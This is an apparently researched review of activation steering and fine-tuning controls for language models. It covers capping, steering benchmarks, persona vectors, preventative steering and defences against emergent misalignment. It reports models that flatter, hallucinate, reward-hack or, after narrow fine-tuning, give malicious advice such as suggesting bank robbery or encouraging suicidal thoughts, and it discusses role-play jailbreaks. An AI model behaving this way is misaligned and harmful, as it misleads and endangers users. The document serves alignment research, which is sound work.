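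Davarmanesh and colleagues, who share an author with the *Science* paper, later ran the same 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B and, with the original choice of token, could steer only 49.3% of them. Success rose to 78.2% when they instead chose, at each layer, the token into which the attention block brought the most information from the added instruction. It reached about 95% when they also replaced the yes-or-no labels with a measure of how strongly the token drew on the instruction, and steered only the layers where this link was statistically reliable. The concepts and the model stayed the same, so most of the original failures came from how the researchers had extracted the vectors.

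### Steering only when needed

A constant push affects every reply, including those that had nothing wrong with them. Conditional steering adds a test. The developer chooses a second vector u and a threshold t, and applies

h' = h + αv if h·u > t, and h' = h otherwise

The vector u could represent a user showing the model their own work, a situation where flattery is likely. Steering only in that situation might have reduced the damage in the dual-stance experiment, where steering against sycophancy also suppressed correct agreement. But the test can also fail, leaving a flattering reply unsteered or steering a harmless one.

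Activation capping builds the condition into the formula. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used it to keep chat models in their usual character. They had three open models answer questions from a shared list of 240 while playing each of 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and averaged the activations for each role. Subtracting the average of the roles from the average for the model's normal, helpful manner gave a direction called the assistant axis. Activations stayed near the assistant end of this axis in long conversations about coding, but drifted away when a simulated user was in emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature.

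Despite its name, their cap sets a minimum:

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

When the projection is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. Otherwise the second term is zero. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in 912,000 sample responses, which is also roughly the average for the model's normal responses. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped eight neighbouring layers out of 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and 16 out of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

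They tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that use a role to draw out harmful answers. The rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one long conversation with a simulated user in distress, the uncapped Llama model ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this. These are good results for such a small change, but Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing scores on these same tests, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it would on new ones.

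The threshold also depends on the language of the conversation. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B. English was the only language in which the model's normal state lay above the English threshold. The cap would therefore alter ordinary replies in the other 30 languages, especially those with little text on the web. They didn't test capped replies in those languages, so the practical harm is unknown.

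This is compatible with the *Science* team's finding that concept vectors transfer between languages. A vector can push activations in a useful direction even if it is only roughly right, while a threshold also has to match where the activations start. The directions also varied between languages. The Spanish assistant axis had a cosine similarity of 0.911 with the English one, but the Swahili axis had only 0.378. Noise in the method is unlikely to explain the gap, because two separate extractions had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili.

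### Why too much strength breaks the text

At the end of its computation, a model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied a simplified model in which these steps come directly after steering. In that model, adding αv raises or lowers each token's score in proportion to α, and some tokens' scores rise more per unit of α than others.

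Suppose the next word can only be "superb", "good" or "the", with starting scores of 0, 2 and 3. Let each unit of a flattery vector add 3 to the score of "superb", 2 to that of "good", and nothing to that of "the". A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, which gives these rounded values:

| Strength α | "superb" | "good" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 26% | 71% |
| 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
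| 3 | 73% | 27% | under 1% |
| 6 | 98% | 2% | under 1% |

At a steering strength of 1, the text becomes warmer and the model can still write "the". At 6, it writes "superb" almost every time, even where the word doesn't fit. The probability of "good" rises and then falls as the strength increases, even though "good" is also a word of praise. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern in their model, and that tokens unrelated to the concept peak before related ones. An intermediate range of strengths usually makes the concept stronger while keeping the choice of words varied. The best strength also depends on the context, which is a reason to adjust it for each prompt.

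Their proof assumes that each concept is a separate set of words, which is untrue of flattery, but they also checked their predictions on eleven language models. A full transformer adds another problem, because its later layers rescale the residual stream before using it. If αv is much longer than h, the rescaled sum points almost exactly along v for every token, so the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the prompt. Performance can drop a lot well before the output turns to gibberish. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work by Stickland and colleagues in which strong steering sometimes reduced performance about as much as halving the computing power used to train the model.

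### Why one vector carries several concepts

A steering vector made from examples of flattery also includes any other feature that happened to accompany flattery in those examples. Adding the vector also affects any concept whose direction isn't perpendicular to it. If v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and u is the unit vector for another concept, adding αv changes the activation's projection on u by α(v·u).

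The earlier example has such a side effect. Suppose the first number in the activation represents the length of the reply, so that u = (1, 0, 0). Then v·u = 0.6, and adding 3v raises the projection on length by 1.8, from 2 to 3.8. The developer meant to change the flattery but has also made the replies longer. At a strength of 0.5, the shift would be only 0.3, and she might not notice it.

Lu and colleagues saw something similar with the assistant axis. When they steered Qwen 3 32B moderately away from the assistant end and asked it to act as a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Under strong steering, Llama and Gemma instead began to write mystical, theatrical prose. The axis separates the assistant from the average of hundreds of characters, many of them bards, ghosts and prophets, so it includes their style as well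 as their identity.

A single vector can also miss part of a concept. After finding the best truthful direction in an attention head, Li and colleagues trained a second probe that had to be perpendicular to it. The second probe still did better than chance, so the information about truth was spread over more than one direction.

If the developer knows about an unwanted overlap, she can subtract it from the vector before steering:

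v' = v − (v·u)u

In the example this leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which no longer affects the first number. She can make this correction only for concepts she has thought to measure. If flattering replies are longer in the model's training data, the corrected vector may also steer less well.

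## Does steering beat prompting and fine-tuning?

The developer has found a vector, chosen a layer and a strength, and tested for side effects. Writing "do not flatter the user" in the prompt would have taken her a minute. The extra work is justified only if steering does better than that prompt on the same task. Until 2025, benchmarks for steering covered only a few methods on very small tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods in a single large test, and prompting performed best.

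### The AxBench comparison

The researchers used two chat models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and steered each at two layers. For each layer they drew 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models. The concepts range from the Golden Gate Bridge to programming code with syntax errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers incorporating each concept, and the researchers added 72 ordinary answers from the model they planned to steer. Most of the methods learned from these examples, but the SAE features didn't need them because the SAEs were already trained.

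Each method then had to bring the concept into answers to ten everyday instructions. A language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for addressing the instruction and for being fluent, and the benchmark combined the grades with a harmonic mean, in which a single zero makes the whole score zero:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A fluent essay about the bridge therefore scores zero if the user asked for a recipe and didn't get one. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept, and reported the score on the other five.

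For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, which the researchers placed before the instruction. They also fine-tuned the models on the 72 positive answers in three ways: ordinary full fine-tuning, LoRA, and LoReFT, a version of representation fine-tuning. These are the scores, out of 2, for the main methods, averaged over the two layers in each model:

| Method | 2B model | 9B model | Overall |
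|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not run | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 |

The full fine-tuning figures cover only 20 concepts because of the cost. ReFT-r1 and difference of means both did better at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model.

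The lowest score above zero is 1, for an answer that gets a 1 on every grade, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the answers steered with SAE features got a zero on at least one grade. For difference of means, the share is at least 76%. With prompting, more than half of the 9B model's answers must have scored above zero.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, was the only steering method to come near the baselines. It learns one vector w that has to serve for both reading and steering. During training, the method takes the reading h·w at every token of a text, sets negative readings to zero, and adds w to the activations in proportion to the average of the largest readings:

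h' = h + (average of the k largest readings) w

An optimiser adjusts w to make the positive example answers more probable, with a penalty on the remaining readings. After training, the researchers add αw as they would any other steering vector, so ReFT-r1 differs from difference of means only in where the vector comes from. ReFT-r1 still scores more than twice as high, which means that much of the weakness of simple steering in this test comes from poor vectors.

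Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. They measured the chance that a method scores a random text with the concept above a random one without it. Difference of means reached 0.942, a linear probe 0.940, and a prompted language model 0.929. The probe was one of the best methods for detecting a concept, although it was one of the worst for steering. For SAEs, choosing each feature by how well it separated the training examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score from 0.165 to 0.157.

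### What the benchmark rewards

In AxBench, the task is to get a model to put a named concept into its text. Chat models have been trained extensively to follow instructions like this, so prompting starts with a large advantage. A developer choosing between prompting and steering has no reason to discount that advantage, even if one could call it unfair to steering.

The SAEs had an advantage too, because every concept on the list came from the label of an SAE feature. But the labels were often poor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated labels lean towards particular words and miss more abstract properties, and they attribute part of the SAEs' weak results to this. For the 2B model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the version from before chat training.

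Our developer wants less flattery, but AxBench only tests adding a concept. Many of its concepts are close to single words, whereas flattery can run through a whole reply without depending on any particular word. The benchmark's answers are at most 128 tokens long, there is no conversation, and no user tries to undo the steering. Its grades don't measure whether a steered model has become worse at arithmetic. AxBench is strong evidence that prompting is the better way to make a model talk about a topic when the model will follow the instruction, but much weaker evidence about the harder cases for which people propose steering.

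Model size may also matter. Prompting scored much higher in the 9B model than in the 2B model, while difference of means stayed level and ReFT-r1 fell slightly. Two models from one family are too few to establish a trend. In the *Science* paper on concept vectors, larger and newer models were easier to steer, so steering may also improve with scale. But current models follow instructions far better than a 9B model from 2024, so in any new comparison steering would have to beat more effective prompts.

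### Choosing better SAE features

Several replies to AxBench argue that its SAE features were badly chosen. A feature's label usually describes the texts that activate it, but strengthening the feature may have a different effect. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov therefore give each feature an output score, based on what it does to the model's output. They convert the feature's direction into the tokens it should favour, strengthen the feature, and check whether the model's predictions shift towards those tokens.

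They tested this on the same two Gemma models by generating 50 short continuations per feature and counting tokens related to the concept. Average success rose when they dropped the features with low output scores, even in the later layers, and it rose more than when they dropped the same number of features at random. The experiment compared SAE features only with one another, so it can guide the choice of a feature but doesn't show that the best ones beat a prompt.

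In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited AxBench, replacing its automated labels with topics that people had chosen. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with subjects such as "baseball". A feature received a tag if its activity predicted which posts carried that tag. The researchers removed rare tags, as well as features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches and clamped each feature at the best of 20 strengths.

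On several forums, the 9B model's scores matched the LoRA result from AxBench, about 0.6, where the original SAE features had scored below 0.2. Prompting still scored higher, and it also improved with the new labels, perhaps because the model understood the simpler topics more easily. The gap between features and prompts mostly closed on the grade for including the concept. The remaining gap must have come largely from steered outputs that ignored the instruction or were badly written, which is the kind of harm one would expect from changing a model's activations. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

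Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with AxBench is uneven because the two papers chose features differently. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts and used whatever feature belonged to each, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the features that best matched some topic and tested those. Like Wu and colleagues, a developer who needs to control flattery has to use whatever features her SAE has for it. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but AxBench reports choosing a strength for each concept, so a single shared strength can't explain the improvement. Better labels and better features probably explain it. Even with the old labels, the features their procedure selected steered better than random ones.

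The judge model's scores are also open to doubt. Jørgensen and Hansen found steered answers that clearly matched the topic but that the judge gave a zero for topic match. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people grade somewhat more generously than the judge, but gave no clear sign that the judge favours one method.

Two more papers support the view that selection matters. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best strategy. An SAE can split one concept across several features, and features that point in nearly the same direction as a trained probe tend to steer about equally well. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the difficulty of steering depends heavily on the layer. At layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the selected features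 needed more than the highest strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36.

### Training the vector

ReFT-r1's lead over difference of means suggests a different remedy, which is to train the vector. One way is to use preferences. The developer pairs a plain reply with a flattering reply to the same question, and an optimiser adjusts the vector until adding it makes the plain reply more probable and the flattering one less so. This trains the vector directly on its effect on what the model writes, whereas a difference of means only records how the two kinds of text differ inside the model.

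Cao and colleagues trained vectors this way in 2024, and Wu, who led AxBench, used the approach in a later 2025 paper. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) cites both as evidence that vectors found by gradient descent steer better than differences of means and do less harm to text quality. But the lowest score in AxBench, 0.026, belongs to a supervised steering vector that Wu and colleagues also trained by gradient descent, using only the positive answers. A trained vector can therefore be the best or worst steering method on the benchmark, depending on the training objective and how the researchers control the vector's length.

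Trained vectors can also do more than change the topic. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) studied models that had improved through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Adding one fixed, trained vector at a lower or middle layer of the original model recovered most of the improvement. Vectors added near the output were easier to interpret, because they favoured a recognisable set of words, but they worked much less well. The effective vectors in the middle layers showed no such preference.

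This complicates the advice to choose features by the words they favour. That advice suits a topic like baseball, which has its own vocabulary, but it may miss a direction that changes how the model works through a problem. The experiment also compares steering with a form of training that takes much more compute. A single vector comes close to matching that training, whereas no steering method in AxBench came close to matching prompting on the larger model.

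### Steering with single neurons

A steering vector may not need any training. Each neuron in a feed-forward block has a fixed output vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. An engineer can add that vector directly, whether or not the neuron is active. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this in open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program.

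They selected neurons by what activates each one and what it contributes to the output, using either a simple similarity search or a Claude agent. They report that the selected neurons' vectors steer behaviour about as well as trained methods. But the neurons were usually less accurate at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the methods again rank differently for detection than for steering.

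Researchers had long avoided single neurons because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the companion post, looks at what neurons add rather than what they respond to. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", but an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

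If the steering result holds up, a developer could look for a suitable neuron without collecting labelled examples or training an SAE. But the AxBench scores show that matching trained vectors is easier than beating a prompt, and "trained methods" range from ReFT-r1 to vectors that barely work. The finding fits best with the work on output scores, since both groups got useful steering from components they had selected for their effects. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner also look at predicting which features will steer, using a feature's connections to later parts of the model.

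### Does one vector work every time?

A developer can learn little about how well steering will work for the next user from an average over 500 concepts and several instructions. A vector that works strongly on half of all inputs and not at all on the rest can have the same average as one that works moderately on every input, but the developer would much rather deploy the second.

In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a steering vector generalised worse than weight training when the inputs changed. The task was to predict the output of a small random network from a list of integers. The researchers froze the model and trained a single vector of 2,048 numbers on 48,000 examples, adding it at the last token of the prompt. The vector failed to generalise when they added 0.5 to every integer. A student model that had learned the task through changes to its weights still predicted better than chance on the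 altered inputs. The task is artificial and has little practical use, but the experiment compares the two methods directly.

The wording of a prompt can matter as much. In the dual-stance experiment, steering against sycophancy reduced correct agreement far more under a neutral framing than under the casual framing used to build the vector. A developer who tested only casual questions would have thought the steering nearly harmless. Similarly, the English threshold for the assistant axis did not suit other languages.

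A steering vector that works early in a conversation may be too weak later, because adding αv always moves the projection by the same amount, wherever the activation started. Suppose flattering replies begin with a projection of 5, and the developer adds −4v to bring them down to 1. If a long, friendly exchange raises the starting point to 7, the same vector leaves them at 3. The drift that Lu and colleagues observed along the assistant axis would cause the same problem. A cap would handle it better than a constant push, because its correction grows with the drift. Lu and colleagues' one example of a cap helping late in a conversation is encouraging, but it isn't enough to estimate how often capping would work.

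Changing the strength can also have unexpected effects. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, including writing with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third. He constructed these vectors deliberately and doesn't claim that every direction behaves this way. But he argues that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that would exclude his examples, in reply to the possible objection that a difference of means is more natural and less likely to have such effects. A developer who tests a vector at strength 2 therefore can't assume it will behave the same way at strength 4, and two vectors she has tested separately need another test together.

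Some evidence suggests that moderate steering does little damage to a model's abilities. In a 2024 case study on social bias, Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features and found that none significantly affected accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, as long as the steering factor stayed between −5 and 5. But MMLU is a narrow check, and it wouldn't detect a model that had become less honest or less willing to follow instructions. In AxBench, the grade for addressing the instruction fell steadily as steering strength rose, whatever the method.

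### When a prompt is not enough

A prompt is usually the best place for a developer to start. If she can say what she wants in a sentence and the model will do it, the AxBench results give her good reason to expect a prompt to work better than a steering vector. Someone who uses a closed model through a company's interface usually can't steer it anyway, because she can't access its activations. If the prompt falls short and she has a few dozen good examples, the same results support trying fine-tuning next. Steering makes sense mainly when an instruction is unavailable or would defeat its own purpose.

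Prompting is sometimes not enough to change a model's behavior. OpenAI's revised prompt for GPT-4o, for example, removed only part of the flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues have shown that adding a praise direction changes how much a model praises. It is plausible that subtracting the direction would work where the prompt failed, but neither case tested this. A proper trial would take a model that keeps flattering after the best available prompt and compare subtracting the direction with further fine-tuning.

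Users can also override a prompt, because their own messages reach the model as text too. They can't type anything that switches off a subtraction in the serving code, but a clever message can still move the activations in ways the vector doesn't counteract. Wu and colleagues list jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, as a weakness of prompting, but AxBench doesn't include any. Lu and colleagues measured resistance to role-play jailbreaks, and their capped models gave far fewer harmful responses than the same models uncapped. Showing an advantage over prompting would also require testing those attacks on models with a carefully written warning in the system prompt.

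In some research, prompting the model would change what is being studied. Suppose a tester wants to know how a model behaves when it believes a situation is real. Telling it "this is not a test" raises the possibility of a test, whereas subtracting a direction for suspicion adds nothing to the text. But a change in the results may still be a side effect of the vector rather than of reduced suspicion.

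Steering also has an advantage over prompting when a prompt can't convey everything the model has to learn, as with what it picks up from reinforcement learning. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* measured at least part of this advantage, finding that a fixed vector recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning. Researchers had to train that vector, though, so the fair comparison is with a small LoRA adapter.

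Finally, the developer may want fine control. She might accept a little warmth towards a nervous beginner and none towards a surgeon checking a dose, and a vector lets her set the amount as a number. Experiments have found that the output changes gradually with strength. In the later layers of the AxBench models, raising the strength brought in more of the concept across almost the whole range, although in the earlier layers the effect rose and then fell. This doesn't show that a vector gives finer control than words do, because AxBench tested 14 strengths for each steering method but only one prompt for each concept. The researchers could also have written 14 prompts of increasing strength, from "mention it in passing" to "talk of nothing else".

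## Can internals guide what a model learns in fine-tuning?

If neither a prompt nor a steering vector gives the developer the chatbot she wants, she can fine-tune the model on examples. The fine-tuning methods in AxBench beat every steering method, but fine-tuning can teach a model things nobody intended. Suppose she trains on transcripts from her best support staff, who know the product well but flatter the customers, and she wants the model to learn the knowledge without the flattery. She could use the model's internals to choose which transcripts to train on, or to change the training itself.

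### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when they trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The insecure code alone therefore can't explain it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give such code to an unsuspecting user.

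In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect in fields other than code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and answer them correctly, with obvious errors, or with subtle ones. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors, which are easier to miss when skimming training data, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

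### What changes inside the model

To see what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after each fine-tuning run and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

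The strongest feature, which the researchers call the toxic persona, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text. It also responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice can then reduce the loss by strengthening a character who gives bad advice, which also strengthens that character's other habits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. The researchers also searched a million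 web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The toxic persona feature can also give early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on good and bad examples mixed in different proportions, and the feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad. Their misalignment test still showed 0% at that point and detected a problem only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

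Repairing the model required no knowledge of the feature. Further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Steering was less effective in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). A version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time, and two ways of steering it towards honesty reduced this to 24.2% and 20.8%. The comparison is rough because the models differed and the second experiment steered towards honesty rather than against misalignment.

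### Persona vectors

Training an SAE for a large model takes a lot of compute. In 2025 Chen and colleagues proposed a method that takes less and starts from a short description of a trait, such as "sycophancy" or "evil". *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A language model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait, once with instructions to show it and once with instructions to avoid it. A second model judges the answers and discards those that don't fit. The researchers then run the remaining answers through the model they want to control, average the activations over all the tokens in each set of answers, and subtract one average from the other.

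The result is a persona vector, v. It is a difference of means, like the one our developer used for flattery, but software automates most of the steps. She gets one vector per layer and keeps the one that steers the model best.

Chen and colleagues also used these vectors to study fine-tuning. For each fine-tuned model, they measured how far its average activation had moved along a persona vector compared with the original model. The further it had moved, the more strongly the model tended to show the corresponding trait, whether the training data was designed to teach that trait or did so by accident. A developer can therefore check a new model for unwanted traits by measuring its shift along a few persona vectors, but only after training it.

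### Flagging examples before training

To predict the shift in advance, she can compare each training reply with the reply the model would have written itself. With v scaled to unit length, the projection difference for a dataset is

ΔP = average of (h(training reply) − h(model's own reply))·v

Take v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) as the flattery vector again. A customer shares a business plan, and the support agent's reply has an average activation of (6, 4, 1), so its projection is 3.6 + 3.2 = 6.8. The model's own reply would have averaged (3, 1, 2), with a projection of 2.6. The difference is 4.2, so training on this example would push the model towards flattery. In a second transcript, the customer announces her wedding. The agent's reply also has a projection of 6.8, but the model's own reply would have been nearly as warm, with a projection of 6.5. The difference is only 0.3, so this example would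 teach the model little flattery. A filter based only on the agents' replies would score both examples the same. ΔP, the average difference across the two examples, is 2.25.

Generating the model's own reply to every example takes a lot of compute. *DataShield* (2026) avoids this by subtracting the projection at the last token of the prompt instead. It uses a direction for complying with requests to rank ordinary instruction data by how much each example might weaken a model's safety training. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples made attacks succeed much more often, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-ranked preserved the models' safety.

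The obvious alternative is to have a language model read each example and look for flattery. Chen and colleagues reported that projections also picked out harmful examples that such a judge had passed, including confident answers to vague requests, which encouraged the model to make things up. Where a judge can detect the fault, using internals may mainly save money. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a filter made from probes on a small model selected training data about as well as the far larger DeepSeek-V3, but that test concerned the general quality of the data, not unwanted traits.

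Either kind of filter has a drawback when the same examples contain both good and bad behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out that filtering then removes useful training signal and may leave only a small clean subset. Our developer has this problem because her most knowledgeable agents also flatter the most.

### Adding the unwanted vector on purpose

Preventative steering, also from Chen and colleagues, keeps all the data and changes the training run. While the model trains, the developer adds the persona vector for the unwanted trait to the residual stream, as in run-time steering. To prevent flattery, for example, she makes the model more flattering during training. After training, she removes the vector and uses the model normally.

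A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose fitting the transcripts requires a projection of 5 on the flattery vector v, and the model's natural value is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 4. If the code adds 4v during training, the projection is already 5, so reducing the loss doesn't require changing the weights in that direction. The model can still learn about the product. When she removes the vector, the projection falls back to 1. If she adds 6v instead, the projection starts at 7, which is too high for the data, so training lowers the weights' own contribution to −1. When she removes the vector, the model then flatters less than it did before fine-tuning.

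Grant and colleagues looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-7B while training it on "evil" replies. At each training step, they measured which way the loss was pushing the activations. In ordinary training, it pushed them further along the evil vector, and adding the vector reversed the push. At strengths that protected the model, the added vector could also make it fit the training data worse, as the overshoot in the example would suggest. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection. But when the researchers deleted the part of the training signal that lay along the evil vector, steering still partly protected the model, so the simple account is incomplete.

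Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the method with steering after training. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Learning unfamiliar facts also made the model more willing to invent others. They then set each method just strong enough to bring hallucination back to its original level:

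| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |
| Steering after fine-tuning | 37% |

Preventative steering left accuracy on MMLU unchanged, while steering at run time after training reduced it substantially. This is a clear advantage, but our developer would care about losing 14 points on the facts she wanted to teach. On harmless medical data, preventative steering barely affected MMLU accuracy and reduced sycophancy and hallucination to about zero, below their starting levels.

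In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) audited preventative steering and found weaker suppression. They fine-tuned three open models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the traits to 89–100%. At the highest steering strength they tested, sycophancy was still 28–76%, and hallucination was at least 70% in every model. They added the vector at one layer, while Chen and Arditi added it at every layer, which may account for part of the gap.

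The audit also found that the vectors changed how often models refused harmful requests, while MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any set of runs. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of attacks from 61% to 22%, though fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably caused much of that weakness. Steering against sycophancy in the same model raised attack success from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark and lowered compliance with unsafe requests on another. These are single runs, so the small shifts may be noise, but the large ones show that a stable MMLU score is a poor test of safety.

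### Projecting a concept out

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the reverse. It removes the unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. For perpendicular unit directions u₁ to uₖ, the code computes

h' = h − (h·u₁)u₁ − … − (h·uₖ)uₖ

This is the removal operation from run-time steering, applied to several directions at once. It also affects the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. Because nothing along these directions reaches the later layers, strengthening them doesn't reduce the training loss, so the optimiser has to fit the examples another way. After training, the developer turns the projection off.

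Casademunt and colleagues found their directions with SAEs or from the main ways activations vary, then read the texts that activated each direction to decide which to remove. They reported that removing the chosen directions greatly reduced emergent misalignment without changing the training data. But in later tests on a wider range of traits, CAFT has done less well than preventative steering.

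### Inoculation with a sentence

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that is closely related to preventative steering but needs no access to activations. The researchers begin every training example with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In one experiment, all the training replies were in Spanish and in capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish" added during training, the model learned to write in capitals but continued to answer in English. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general behaviour.

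Our developer could add "You flatter every customer" to her transcripts in a minute. In *Inoculation Prompting*, another 2025 paper, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions tend to work better the more reliably they produce the unwanted behaviour in the original model. They used the method to reduce sycophancy, toxicity and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task).

Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering and inoculation at matched strengths. They wrote the evil training replies in capital letters and chose settings at which each method still let the model learn about half of the capitalisation. On the ordinary evil data, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil without either method, 33.3 with preventative steering, and 31.6 with inoculation. Stronger settings blocked the evil almost completely, but also stopped the model from learning to write in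 capitals.

Steering did much better than inoculation when the model already had the trait. When an evil model was trained further on evil data, preventative steering left it 61 points less evil than ordinary training did, while inoculation made a difference of less than one point. The comparison was somewhat unfair to inoculation, because Grant and colleagues drew from three prompts at random, and a single fixed prompt works better. With a fixed prompt and a milder evil model, inoculation improved the result by 4.8 points and steering by 28.2.

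### Head-to-head tests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team says that a good test task for the field is to stop emergent misalignment without changing the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues ran such a test in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), and also included competing methods that do change the data. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice.

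One black-box rival adds a penalty for drifting from the original model:

loss = usual loss + λ × KL(new model, original model)

KL measures how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An alternative method mixes in 5% of harmless examples, chosen either at random or by picking those whose answers a misaligned model assigns much lower probability to than an aligned one does, excluding refusals. The second way of choosing examples requires the models' output probabilities but no interpretation of their activations.

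The first three columns of results are averages over the four datasets. The last column comes from a separate experiment that used reinforcement learning to train a 3B model on mathematics. The model's accuracy was 66% before training.

| Method | Broad misalignment, 7B | Broad misalignment, 32B | Bad answers in the trained field, 7B | Maths accuracy, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 30.3% | 35.7% | 91% |
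| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 0.6% | 22.8% | 38% |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0% | 4.5% | 36.3% | not run |
| Random harmless data | 2.2% | 5.2% | 35.5% | 91% |
| Drift penalty | 1.6% | 2.8% | 19.2% | 88% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 4.5% | 34.6% | 91% |

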